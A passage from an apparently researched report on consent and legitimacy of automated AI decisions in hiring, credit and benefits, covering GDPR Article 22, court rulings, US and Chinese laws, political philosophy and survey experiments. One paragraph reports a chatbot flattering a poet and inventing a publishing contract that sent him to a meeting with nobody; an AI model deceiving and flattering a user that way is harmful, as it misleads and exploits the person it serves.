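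According to Chicago Booth's summary, who benefits in Jabarian and Reshidi's model depends on what each side knows. If the employer ignores applicants' choice of interviewer, applicants gain because they can pick the one who makes them look better, and the employer makes more good hires but also more bad ones. If the employer takes the choice into account and applicants don't know, the employer and the strongest applicants gain while weaker ones lose. If applicants do know, the employer and strong applicants gain slightly, and weaker applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

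Secretly using applicants' choice of interviewer as evidence about them is the clearest problem for consent. Applicants think they are only choosing an interviewer, so they don't know what they are agreeing to. Telling them would fix this, but it would not make them free to refuse.

Assigning interviewers at random or giving everyone both interviews removes the signal, but also the choice. Giving everyone both performs best in the researchers' simulations, but better matches between workers and jobs would do little to reassure someone who did not want an AI to assess her. An employer that wants to keep the choice meaningful could hide it from whoever makes the hiring decision. This is practical when the decision-maker sees only a score, but not when she listens to a recording in which the interviewer is clearly a machine.

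### The illusion of opting

The mechanisms so far affect a particular choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can also weaken people's ability to make important choices at all. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used *opting* for big decisions that change a person, are hard to reverse and mean giving up another possible life. She contrasted it with *converting*, in which people are pushed into a new outlook, and *drifting*, in which small steps commit people to a path before they realise it. Ji's illusion of opting occurs when people seem to be making a meaningful choice but an AI has moved them towards converting or drifting.

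Ji opens with the case of a security guard in China who wrote poetry in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting to sign it. There was no contract, and nobody came. A more ordinary case is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

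Drift is a useful idea for understanding consent to AI decisions. Doctronic's returning patients in Utah, for example, could drift into letting an AI decide for them once physicians stop checking renewals in advance. No one has threatened or tricked them, and each renewal is a small, reasonable step. Ji also observes that a system shapes the options before anyone is asked to choose, such as when it turns merit into a score. An applicant who can choose between two interviewers still can't choose what either counts as merit.

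But Ji's argument is conceptual and includes no way to measure the illusion. Ji thinks it can arise even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure, so it is hard to say what would show that someone had really opted. A critic could use the idea to dismiss almost any choice that involved AI. Parents, teachers and careers advisers also shape what people think they want. Ji accepts this but says AI is different because it compresses a slow and open process into a confident plan. This claim is plausible but would need evidence.

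The idea also fits some decisions much better than others. Choosing a career can change what a person values, whereas agreeing to a ten-minute AI interview for a call-centre job usually doesn't. Most people who accept AI screening know they want the job but have no good way to refuse the screening. Ji's proposals are most useful where a system guides people over months or years. They include recording the assumptions behind the system's recommendations and giving people a way back to the options it led them to abandon.

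### Telling hard choices from coerced ones

Defenders of AI decision-making can reply that every choice has drawbacks and that human alternatives take time and money. If an employer receives 5,000 applications and a recruiter spends ten minutes on each, reading them takes 833 hours. Somebody has to pay for that, through lower profits, higher prices or fewer jobs. In a health service with a fixed number of doctors, a patient who insists on a human may lengthen the wait for someone sicker. Defenders can also argue that if any disadvantage of refusing made consent invalid, nobody could validly consent to anything.

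The reply is right that a hard choice can still be a free one, and that institutions don't have to make both options equally attractive. But it doesn't justify costs that an institution adds on purpose, or the removal of options that people are owed. Six questions help to separate the two:

| Question | Suggests a hard but free choice | Suggests that consent is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person lose by refusing? | A benefit she had no claim to | Something she is already owed |
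| Why are there no better options? | Circumstances the institution did not create | The institution removed or blocked them |
| How large is the cost of refusing? | About what the human alternative costs to provide | Much more than that |
| Is the AI's decision part of the service? | Yes, the service could not work without a decision | No, the institution has attached it to something people need |
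| How does the institution present the choice? | Refusing is as easy to find and do as accepting | Agreement falls sharply when the page is neutral |
| What happens to people who refuse? | Their refusal does not affect the decision | The institution secretly holds it against them |

Threatening to withhold what someone is owed normally invalidates their consent if they have no reasonable way to resist. Charging a somewhat inflated price for human review is less serious. It may only make the terms unfair, in which case the institution should refund the difference and the decision can stand.

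By these tests, a small company is offering applicants a hard choice at worst if it receives thousands of applications, says plainly that software will screen them, and competes with employers that do not use AI. A state benefits office is coercing claimants, even if they all click "I agree", when it makes AI assessment a condition of payments they are entitled to and those who want a human must wait ten weeks because the office dismissed its caseworkers.

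Many cases fall in between. If the largest employer in a small town adopts AI screening, it may have no duty to provide a human reader and may not have driven away the other employers, so on Wertheimer's account it would not be coercing applicants. The philosopher Joan McGregor would disagree. In her view, if a weaker party depends on a stronger one to avoid serious harm, the stronger party coerces the weaker one by taking advantage of that dependence, however it came about. On either view, the employer has a good reason to offer a human assessment. Its applicants cannot go elsewhere, so continuing to apply does not show that they accept its methods willingly.

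## What does the law count as consent to an automated decision?

A ticked box may be all the consent an employer in Illinois needs before software assesses a recorded interview, but in Germany it would probably do little to establish consent. Most laws on automated decisions allow some of them without consent and protect people in other ways, so this difference matters less than it seems. Lawmakers' three main tools are requiring consent before the decision, offering an opt-out, and letting people contest the result afterwards.

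### Article 22, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the model for many later laws. Article 22 gives people a right not to have software alone make a decision about them, for example by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

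Article 22 does not apply when a recruiter weighs a software score and then decides for herself. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, it still applies if she approves whatever the software recommends. The authorities say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to the test suggested earlier for arbitrators.

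A solely automated decision is lawful if it falls under one of three exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists them as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. The contract exception can cover hiring. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without automated sifting. An employer with 400 applications would have trouble making that argument, since a recruiter could read them all in a couple of weeks.

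People keep some protection even when an exception applies. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute itself must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

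In the waiver account's terms, someone who consents under Article 22 gives up her claim to have a human make the initial decision but keeps her claim to an appeal. An employer cannot use the consent form to take away the appeal.

### When is consent free?

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 22 also requires consent to an automated decision to be explicit, so continuing with an application after reading a notice is not enough. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so an applicant who withdraws consent after being rejected can no longer stop the decision, but she can still contest it.

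Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a contract or service was conditional on consent to processing that the contract did not need. Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that consent should not be a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when one is a public authority.

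Employment is the other standard case of imbalance. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer freely. It allows exceptions when refusal has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere. Similarly, an employer that wanted valid consent to AI screening would presumably have to offer an alternative human assessment that is no slower and no less likely to lead to a job.

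The GDPR's test for consent is stricter than Wertheimer's account of coercion. An applicant does not have to show that the employer threatened her or owed her a human reader, only that she could not refuse without losing out. The test may therefore also invalidate the consent of an applicant who really does prefer the AI. But it affects only one of the three exceptions, and an employer that cannot rely on consent will try to use the contract exception instead.

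### Two rulings about credit scores

The exceptions matter only if there is a "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data about her that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

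The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, according to the order as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Otherwise, the bank would have to answer for the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it to the woman. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

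The ruling also helped to settle an old dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that it could be read either way. If it were only a right to invoke, an employer could automate every rejection until somebody objected. The court treated it as a prohibition in principle, so the employer needs an exception from the start, even if no applicant complains.

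Workday's defence in the Mobley case, that it is only a software vendor, resembles SCHUFA's. In Europe, a vendor whose scores largely determine whom employers interview could itself be making automated decisions. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned credit agencies, and a court would still have to determine how heavily each employer relied on the score.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved, but she had trouble getting the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what such information must contain.

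In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a list of every computational step is not enough, because the person could not use either to challenge the decision. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This resembles the counterfactual reasons that made automated decisions seem much fairer in the German letter experiment. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

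The ruling guarantees people an explanation sufficient to contest a decision, but the explanation may not accurately describe the system. A regulator can check an explanation of a fixed scoring formula by changing one input and running the formula again. A language model that ranks applicants may give a different answer to the same résumé on a second run, so any statement about what would have changed the result is less reliable.

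### Where European law stands in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would have set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

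A less noticeable change may matter more. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The employer with 400 applications could then use the contract exception even though its recruiter had time to read them. With that option, few employers would ask for consent, since a court might find it invalid.

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, has wavered on the changes to Article 22. Its first draft appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's compromise text of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again worded the article as a right, but its preamble still said that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. The preamble added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods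 should use the least intrusive one.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Parliament's negotiations have paused because of divisions in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

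Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI's role in it if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers *high-risk* systems, including most hiring software. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the final decision, but it doesn't give people a right to opt out or appeal.

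The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. As first proposed, a separate amending law would postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for hiring. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on that law on May 7. Article 86 depends on the high-risk rules to define which systems it covers. If those rules start later, an applicant who invokes the article in the meantime can expect an argument about whether it applies yet.

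The EU has largely given up on consent for people who work through apps such as Uber. According to the preamble to its Platform Work Directive, these workers cannot freely refuse, so platforms should not rely on their consent to process their data. The directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Employees in ordinary jobs have no equivalent protections. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the GDPR, the AI Act and the directive together still leave some management software uncovered, and that a system can comply with data protection law while setting workers unreasonable targets.

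The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. For ordinary data, an organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a statute to automate a significant decision. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

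British law has moved from relying on consent before an automated decision to letting people contest it afterwards. This is more honest than asking applicants to tick a consent box when they cannot refuse, but it leaves the people who have just been rejected to catch mistakes.

### Consent, opt-out or contestation elsewhere

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their recorded interviews. Employers must first tell applicants that AI will be used and explain in general terms how it works and what characteristics it evaluates. But employers do not have to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse, so refusing may end their application, and consent given without that alternative is not free.

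California lets people opt out of some automated decisions, with large exceptions. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision technology cover important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Companies already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business must give notice before it uses the technology and let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess how well people would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

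New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does not guarantee job candidates an opt-out from automated tools. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool. The notice must tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules state that the employer does not have to provide an alternative.

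Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) is stronger as written. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article does not specify what must happen next, such as how soon a human must decide.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it to June 30, 2026 while debating how to narrow it. The 2024 text is more useful as a model than as a guide to applicants' current rights. It required notice before a decision and, after an unfavorable one, a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

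| Law | Consent before | Opt-out | Contest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | One of three exceptions | No separate right | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a challenge |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | No | No | Explanation only |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Mainly for sensitive data | No | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a challenge |
| Illinois, video interviews | Yes | No | No |
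| California | No | Yes, with exceptions | Appeal, if the employer offers it instead of the opt-out |
| New York City | No | A request the employer can refuse | No |
| China, Article 24 | No | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Explanation |
| Colorado, 2024 text | No | No | Reasons, correction and appeal |

### One rejected applicant under three laws

Suppose a 55-year-old accountant is one of 400 applicants for a job. Software ranks the applications, and a recruiter reads the top 30. The accountant is ranked 212th because the software misread a date and recorded a six-year career gap that she never had. She receives a standard rejection.

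In Berlin, she has a good case that this was a solely automated decision, since no human looked at her application. The employer would have to name an exception that allows such a decision. It could hardly claim that she consented freely if refusing meant not applying, and 400 applications may be too few to make automation necessary under the contract exception. She can ask which data the software used, have the wrong date corrected, and demand that a person reconsider her application. If the employer refuses, she can complain to the regulator or sue. She has no right to an interview, however. The employer also normally has a month to answer her request, and in the Philippine hiring experiment, successful applicants started work within about three weeks, so someone else may have the job by the time she gets a reply.

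In Los Angeles, she should have received a notice before the software ranked her, if the employer is large enough to be covered by the state's privacy law and the 2027 deadline has passed. If the employer relies on the hiring exception, she has no right to opt out or appeal. She can still ask how the software worked in her case and what part its output played in the decision, and she can ask the employer to correct the date. She could then argue that software that misreads dates does not work for its purpose. If she is right, the exception would not apply.

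A New York applicant would have received notice and could have looked up the audit before applying. The audit would not have shown how the tool treated applicants of different ages, because the law requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. After the rejection, Local Law 144 gives her no right to an explanation, correction or appeal. She can ask what kind of data the tool collected and where it came from. She can also bring a discrimination claim under other laws, but one misread date would not be enough evidence.

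Her prospects are best in Berlin because she has a chance to discover the error there and make someone look at it, even though German law is also the most sceptical of her consent. Job seekers in the conjoint experiment valued an appeal about as much as an opt-out, but only the appeal would have helped her, because she had no reason to avoid the software until it made the error.

### Do people use these rights, and do employers comply?

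The clearest evidence on compliance comes from New York, but it is weak. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool does so, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

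The city's enforcement did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years, in a city of eight million. The department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. There were probably so few complaints because hardly anyone knows when a tool has rejected them or expects to gain anything by complaining, though it is possible that applicants are content.

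In Europe, the best-known successes come from organised workers. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights. Some of them had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that those decisions were solely automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because its riders had no proper way to get a human to review automated decisions.

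These cases show that the rights can work, but the drivers had a union and specialist lawyers, and they could compare their experiences. A rejected applicant usually knows none of the other applicants. There is also little sign that the law has discouraged employers from using AI. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a survey in which 42% of EU employers used it for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose. The figure does not distinguish advice from automated rejection, so it does not show how many of these employers need an exception under Article 22.

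Access requests may also become harder to use. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would let organisations refuse requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer could try to use this against an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. According to Turki, a European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Council's May draft is narrower and requires the organisation to show abusive intent. But its examples of abuse include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and employers' lawyers would probably try to rely on that phrase.

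## Can a public authorise AI decision-makers without each person's consent?

Nobody chooses their judge or tax office, yet most people accept that both may make decisions about them. Whether an AI could take an official's place depends on what gives the state its right to decide and whether that right extends to software.

Suppose an AI decides every claim for help with rent, under rules that parliament has passed, and claimants cannot opt out. It decides 97% of claims correctly, compared with 92% for the human officials it replaced.

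### Have people already consented?

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) that people can consent to a government without saying so. He held that anyone who uses a country's territory, even just by renting a room for a week or travelling on the highway, gives *tacit consent* to obey its laws while there. By this reasoning, people who claim benefits would have agreed, by living in the country, to let its benefits officers decide their claims, whether those officers are human or AI.

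David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying counts as consent only if people can realistically leave. A poor worker who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages cannot simply emigrate. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying on board, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Someone who needs help with her rent is in much the same position as Hume's worker.

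In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can express consent. If the chairman of a board proposes a meeting on Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed to it. They know that he is asking, they have time to answer, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. Living in a country meets hardly any of these conditions, so Simmons concludes that few people have consented to their governments, even tacitly.

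Applying for a benefit is a deliberate act, so it looks more like consent than living somewhere does. But it also fails Simmons's conditions if the only way to object is to go without the rent money. People can still have other moral reasons to follow a law, so Simmons does not conclude that they may do as they please. If he is right, though, human officials cannot base their authority on consent any more than an AI can.

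### Is being right enough?

Joseph Raz's account of authority does not require consent. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that one person normally has authority over another if accepting the first person's directives would help the other follow the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. He calls this the *normal justification thesis*. A taxpayer, for example, has good reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals but cannot work out alone how much that is. If the tax office is better at working it out, she should follow its assessment.

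The AI benefits officer does fairly well by Raz's standard. A claimant has reason to take the money the law entitles her to and no more, and the AI can probably apply hundreds of pages of rules better than she can. Raz also thinks people should generally follow an authority even when it makes a mistake, because someone who obeys only when she agrees is still relying on her own judgment.

However, this kind of authority varies from person to person. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. A benefits claimant may know less than the AI about the rules but more about whether the man staying with her is a partner or a cousin. Raz's account also fits advice and instructions better than refusals. An AI that refuses a valid claim exercises power over the claimant without helping her to follow her own reasons,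 and the state must justify that power to her even if the AI is usually right.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. An accountant may know exactly how much tax his neighbour owes, but that does not entitle him to collect it. Estlund adds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. A claimant might believe the 97% figure and still suspect that the remaining mistakes fall mostly on people like her.

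Estlund's objection works well against an AI that would set benefit levels, but less well against one that only applies them. Governments hire benefits officers for their competence, without electing them, and the officers get their authority from the legislature. An AI might get its authority the same way.

### Authority from the legislature

On the democratic view, citizens have an equal say in choosing a legislature, which makes the rules that officials apply. Someone who voted for the losing side has not consented to the result, but she had as much say as anyone else. Many philosophers, notably John Rawls in *Political Liberalism*, add a requirement of *public justification*, under which the state must be able to defend its use of power with reasons that people of differing values could reasonably accept. A government that uses AI to decide claims could meet this requirement by showing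 that the AI makes fewer mistakes and pays people sooner, but not by arguing that it saves money because confused claimants give up.

German constitutional law sets out in unusual detail how officials' authority derives from voters. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an act of government should have both *substantive legitimacy* and *personal legitimacy*. It has substantive legitimacy if it rests on a decision of the legislature, which must pass an explicit statute before the state may interfere with anyone's freedom or property. It has personal legitimacy if the person acting is a public official whose appointment can be traced back through the government to parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public power, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise.

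A statute could give the AI benefits officer substantive legitimacy. Personal legitimacy is harder to establish, because no one appoints software to an office or can dismiss it for misconduct. One answer is to treat the AI as a tool of the official who runs the agency. Engel points out that traffic lights long ago replaced police officers at junctions, and nobody asks who appointed them. Unlike a traffic light, though, a benefits officer may have to use judgment, for example to decide whether two people live as a couple or whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline. Having an official sign each decision would formally restore personal legitimacy, but would be another case of human-washing if she had no time to read the files.

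Judgment also brings in values that parliament never chose. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models three dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In two of the dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three models were quite willing. Instructions to reason differently clearly affected Google's Gemini but hardly affected Meta's Llama. Benefit claims are much less dramatic, and newer models may respond differently. But an agency that replaces one model with another could change how it treats missed deadlines without any change in the law, so it should test for such differences before switching.

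### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

Even a properly passed statute may not make an AI system's decisions legitimate if nobody can understand how the system applies it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher extends Estlund's argument against rule by experts to government by algorithm, which he calls *algocracy*. He argues that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that increasingly complex algorithms make both harder. Danaher doubts that society can easily resist such systems, because they are useful. He also doubts that human reviewers will keep up with them.

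One reply is that people do not understand human officials either. Engel accepts that the brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but notes that people have had thousands of years to learn to deal with each other. A claimant can usually tell when an official has lost patience or misheard her, and she knows roughly what to do about it. She has no such experience with the AI, though she may gain some as these systems become common.

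In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He concludes that the powerful have a duty to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them, to the community as well as to the person affected.

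An agency can give one of these kinds of explanation without the other. It might correctly tell each rejected claimant which document was missing, while no one outside the agency could discover that it asks immigrants for twice as many documents. Lazar's requirement is met if journalists, opposition politicians or researchers could find this out, even if most citizens take no interest. Even with an opaque model, an agency could partly meet the requirement by publishing the rules it applies, the model's error rates for different groups and the names of the officials who can change the model.

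### What citizens think of AI in government

Political scientists often divide perceived legitimacy into three parts. *Input legitimacy* depends on whether citizens can influence a decision, *throughput legitimacy* on whether the process is fair, and *output legitimacy* on whether the results are good.

The experiment by Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured all three. In April 2019, 572 people read about how the European Union might divide up its annual budget. Some read that politicians would decide, as they do now, others that an AI would decide alone, and the rest that an AI would make proposals for politicians to pass. The budget itself was the same in every version. The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians alone:

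| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | No detectable difference |
| Achievement of the EU's goals (output) | −0.22 | No detectable difference |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | −0.35 | No detectable difference |

Participants thought that AI reduced citizens' influence even when politicians had the final say. They rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5 when politicians decided without AI. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59% of them with a university-level education, so these differences may be larger or smaller among the wider public.

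Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, obtained similar results with a larger sample that matched the German population in age, gender and education. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 people read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version an AI proposed the sites, and in the other a council of citizens did. A public authority gave the final approval in both. Participants rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower in the AI version. They rated the fairness of the process almost identically, and a true difference much larger than 0.1 points is unlikely given the data.

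The penalty for the AI is surprisingly small, given that the alternative was a council that let citizens take part. Lünich and colleagues note that the gap might shrink further if the AI replaced ordinary civil servants. They also told some participants that energy was a matter of national security, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. This did not detectably change how people rated the AI, so the study provides no evidence that a government can win approval for AI by declaring an emergency, though many participants probably already saw energy as a security issue.

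Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and neither directly measured whether participants thought the decision-maker was entitled to decide. The input questions covered whether "people like me" could influence the decision. Someone could answer no and still think the government had the right to make it, just as most people think courts have the right to make judgments the public can't influence.

It is also unclear whether people want influence for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment Engel describes, participants paid 30% of their earnings as a tax, which went to charitable or similar causes on a list of ten. They could pay a little more for a say in which causes received the money, and they paid more for a greater say. But most believed, correctly, that other participants would also favour causes they liked. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants bought influence mainly to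 get the results they wanted. If citizens think the same way about government, an AI that reliably delivers good results could make up for some lost influence, but only among people who agree on what good results are.

### Losers' consent

Democracies depend on people accepting decisions they voted against. Political scientists call this *losers' consent*, but in this report's terms it is acceptance combined with perceived legitimacy, because the losers do not authorise anything.

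*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could encourage it by informing a decision instead of making one. The 181 US participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic workers. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other people's positions, which an AI had predicted from those people's interviews, and could click on individuals to hear them describe their experiences. Every participant then learned that the vote had gone against them.

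People who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). If responses follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.71 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 76th percentile. They also said they were more willing to comply, but that effect was about half as large (0.34) and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). They seem to have become more accepting of defeat even though their opinions on the proposals did not detectably change.

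The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also seemed to weaken the chart's benefit. Among people who had done the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. This resembles the frustration effect Folger and colleagues described.

The experiment also shows how easily someone could abuse such a tool. The researchers fixed the results in advance and chose which people appeared on the chart to match, yet participants gained trust in the vote. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing a vote, but a government could do the same to make an unpopular decision look like the will of the majority. Anyone who uses such a tool for real decisions should let outsiders check the count.

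### When the majority does not bear the errors

Majority approval is weaker support for an AI benefits officer than for a public holiday, because most voters will never have a claim refused. Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters receive benefits. A new system would save every voter $50 a year in tax but wrongly refuse 20 more of them benefits worth $3,000 each. If everyone votes according to their own finances, 80% will approve the system, even though the 20 claimants would lose $60,000 in total and the tax savings would total only $50,000.

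People do not vote only on their financial interests, so the views of welfare claimants and non-claimants matter too. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first two of their three studies, participants considered AI systems that would usually decide claims weeks sooner than a public servant but reject more people by mistake. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Other participants answered as if they belonged to the other group.

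| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in wrongful rejections that people would accept for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

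Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even in Britain, where participants earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant did not detectably improve their guesses. A politician who has never claimed benefits may therefore sincerely believe that claimants want faster decisions and be wrong about how much accuracy they would give up for speed.

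The third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, suggests one reason for the difference. Both groups cared a great deal about wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising, since claimants are the ones who wait. Perhaps they care about things the study did not include, such as how an office treats them.

In the British study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, but it had no detectable effect on how they felt about the AI. Job seekers, by contrast, strongly preferred hiring systems that allowed appeals, though comparing systems with and without appeals may have drawn their attention to this feature. An appeal is also less useful to someone who cannot pay this month's rent and may wait months for an answer.

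A gap of six points out of 100 is modest, and the two groups' answers overlap a lot. The results also don't show that AI makes more mistakes than officials do, because the researchers wrote that difference into the scenarios. Taxpayers have a legitimate interest in a system they pay for, so it would be hard to justify giving claimants a veto. But the findings are a good reason to ask claimants separately, and to give their answers extra weight on how many wrongful refusals are too many. A national average can't replace asking them separately, because claimants are too small a group. They made up only a fifth of the American sample, which resembled the population, so even a strong objection from all of them would barely have changed the average.

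### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

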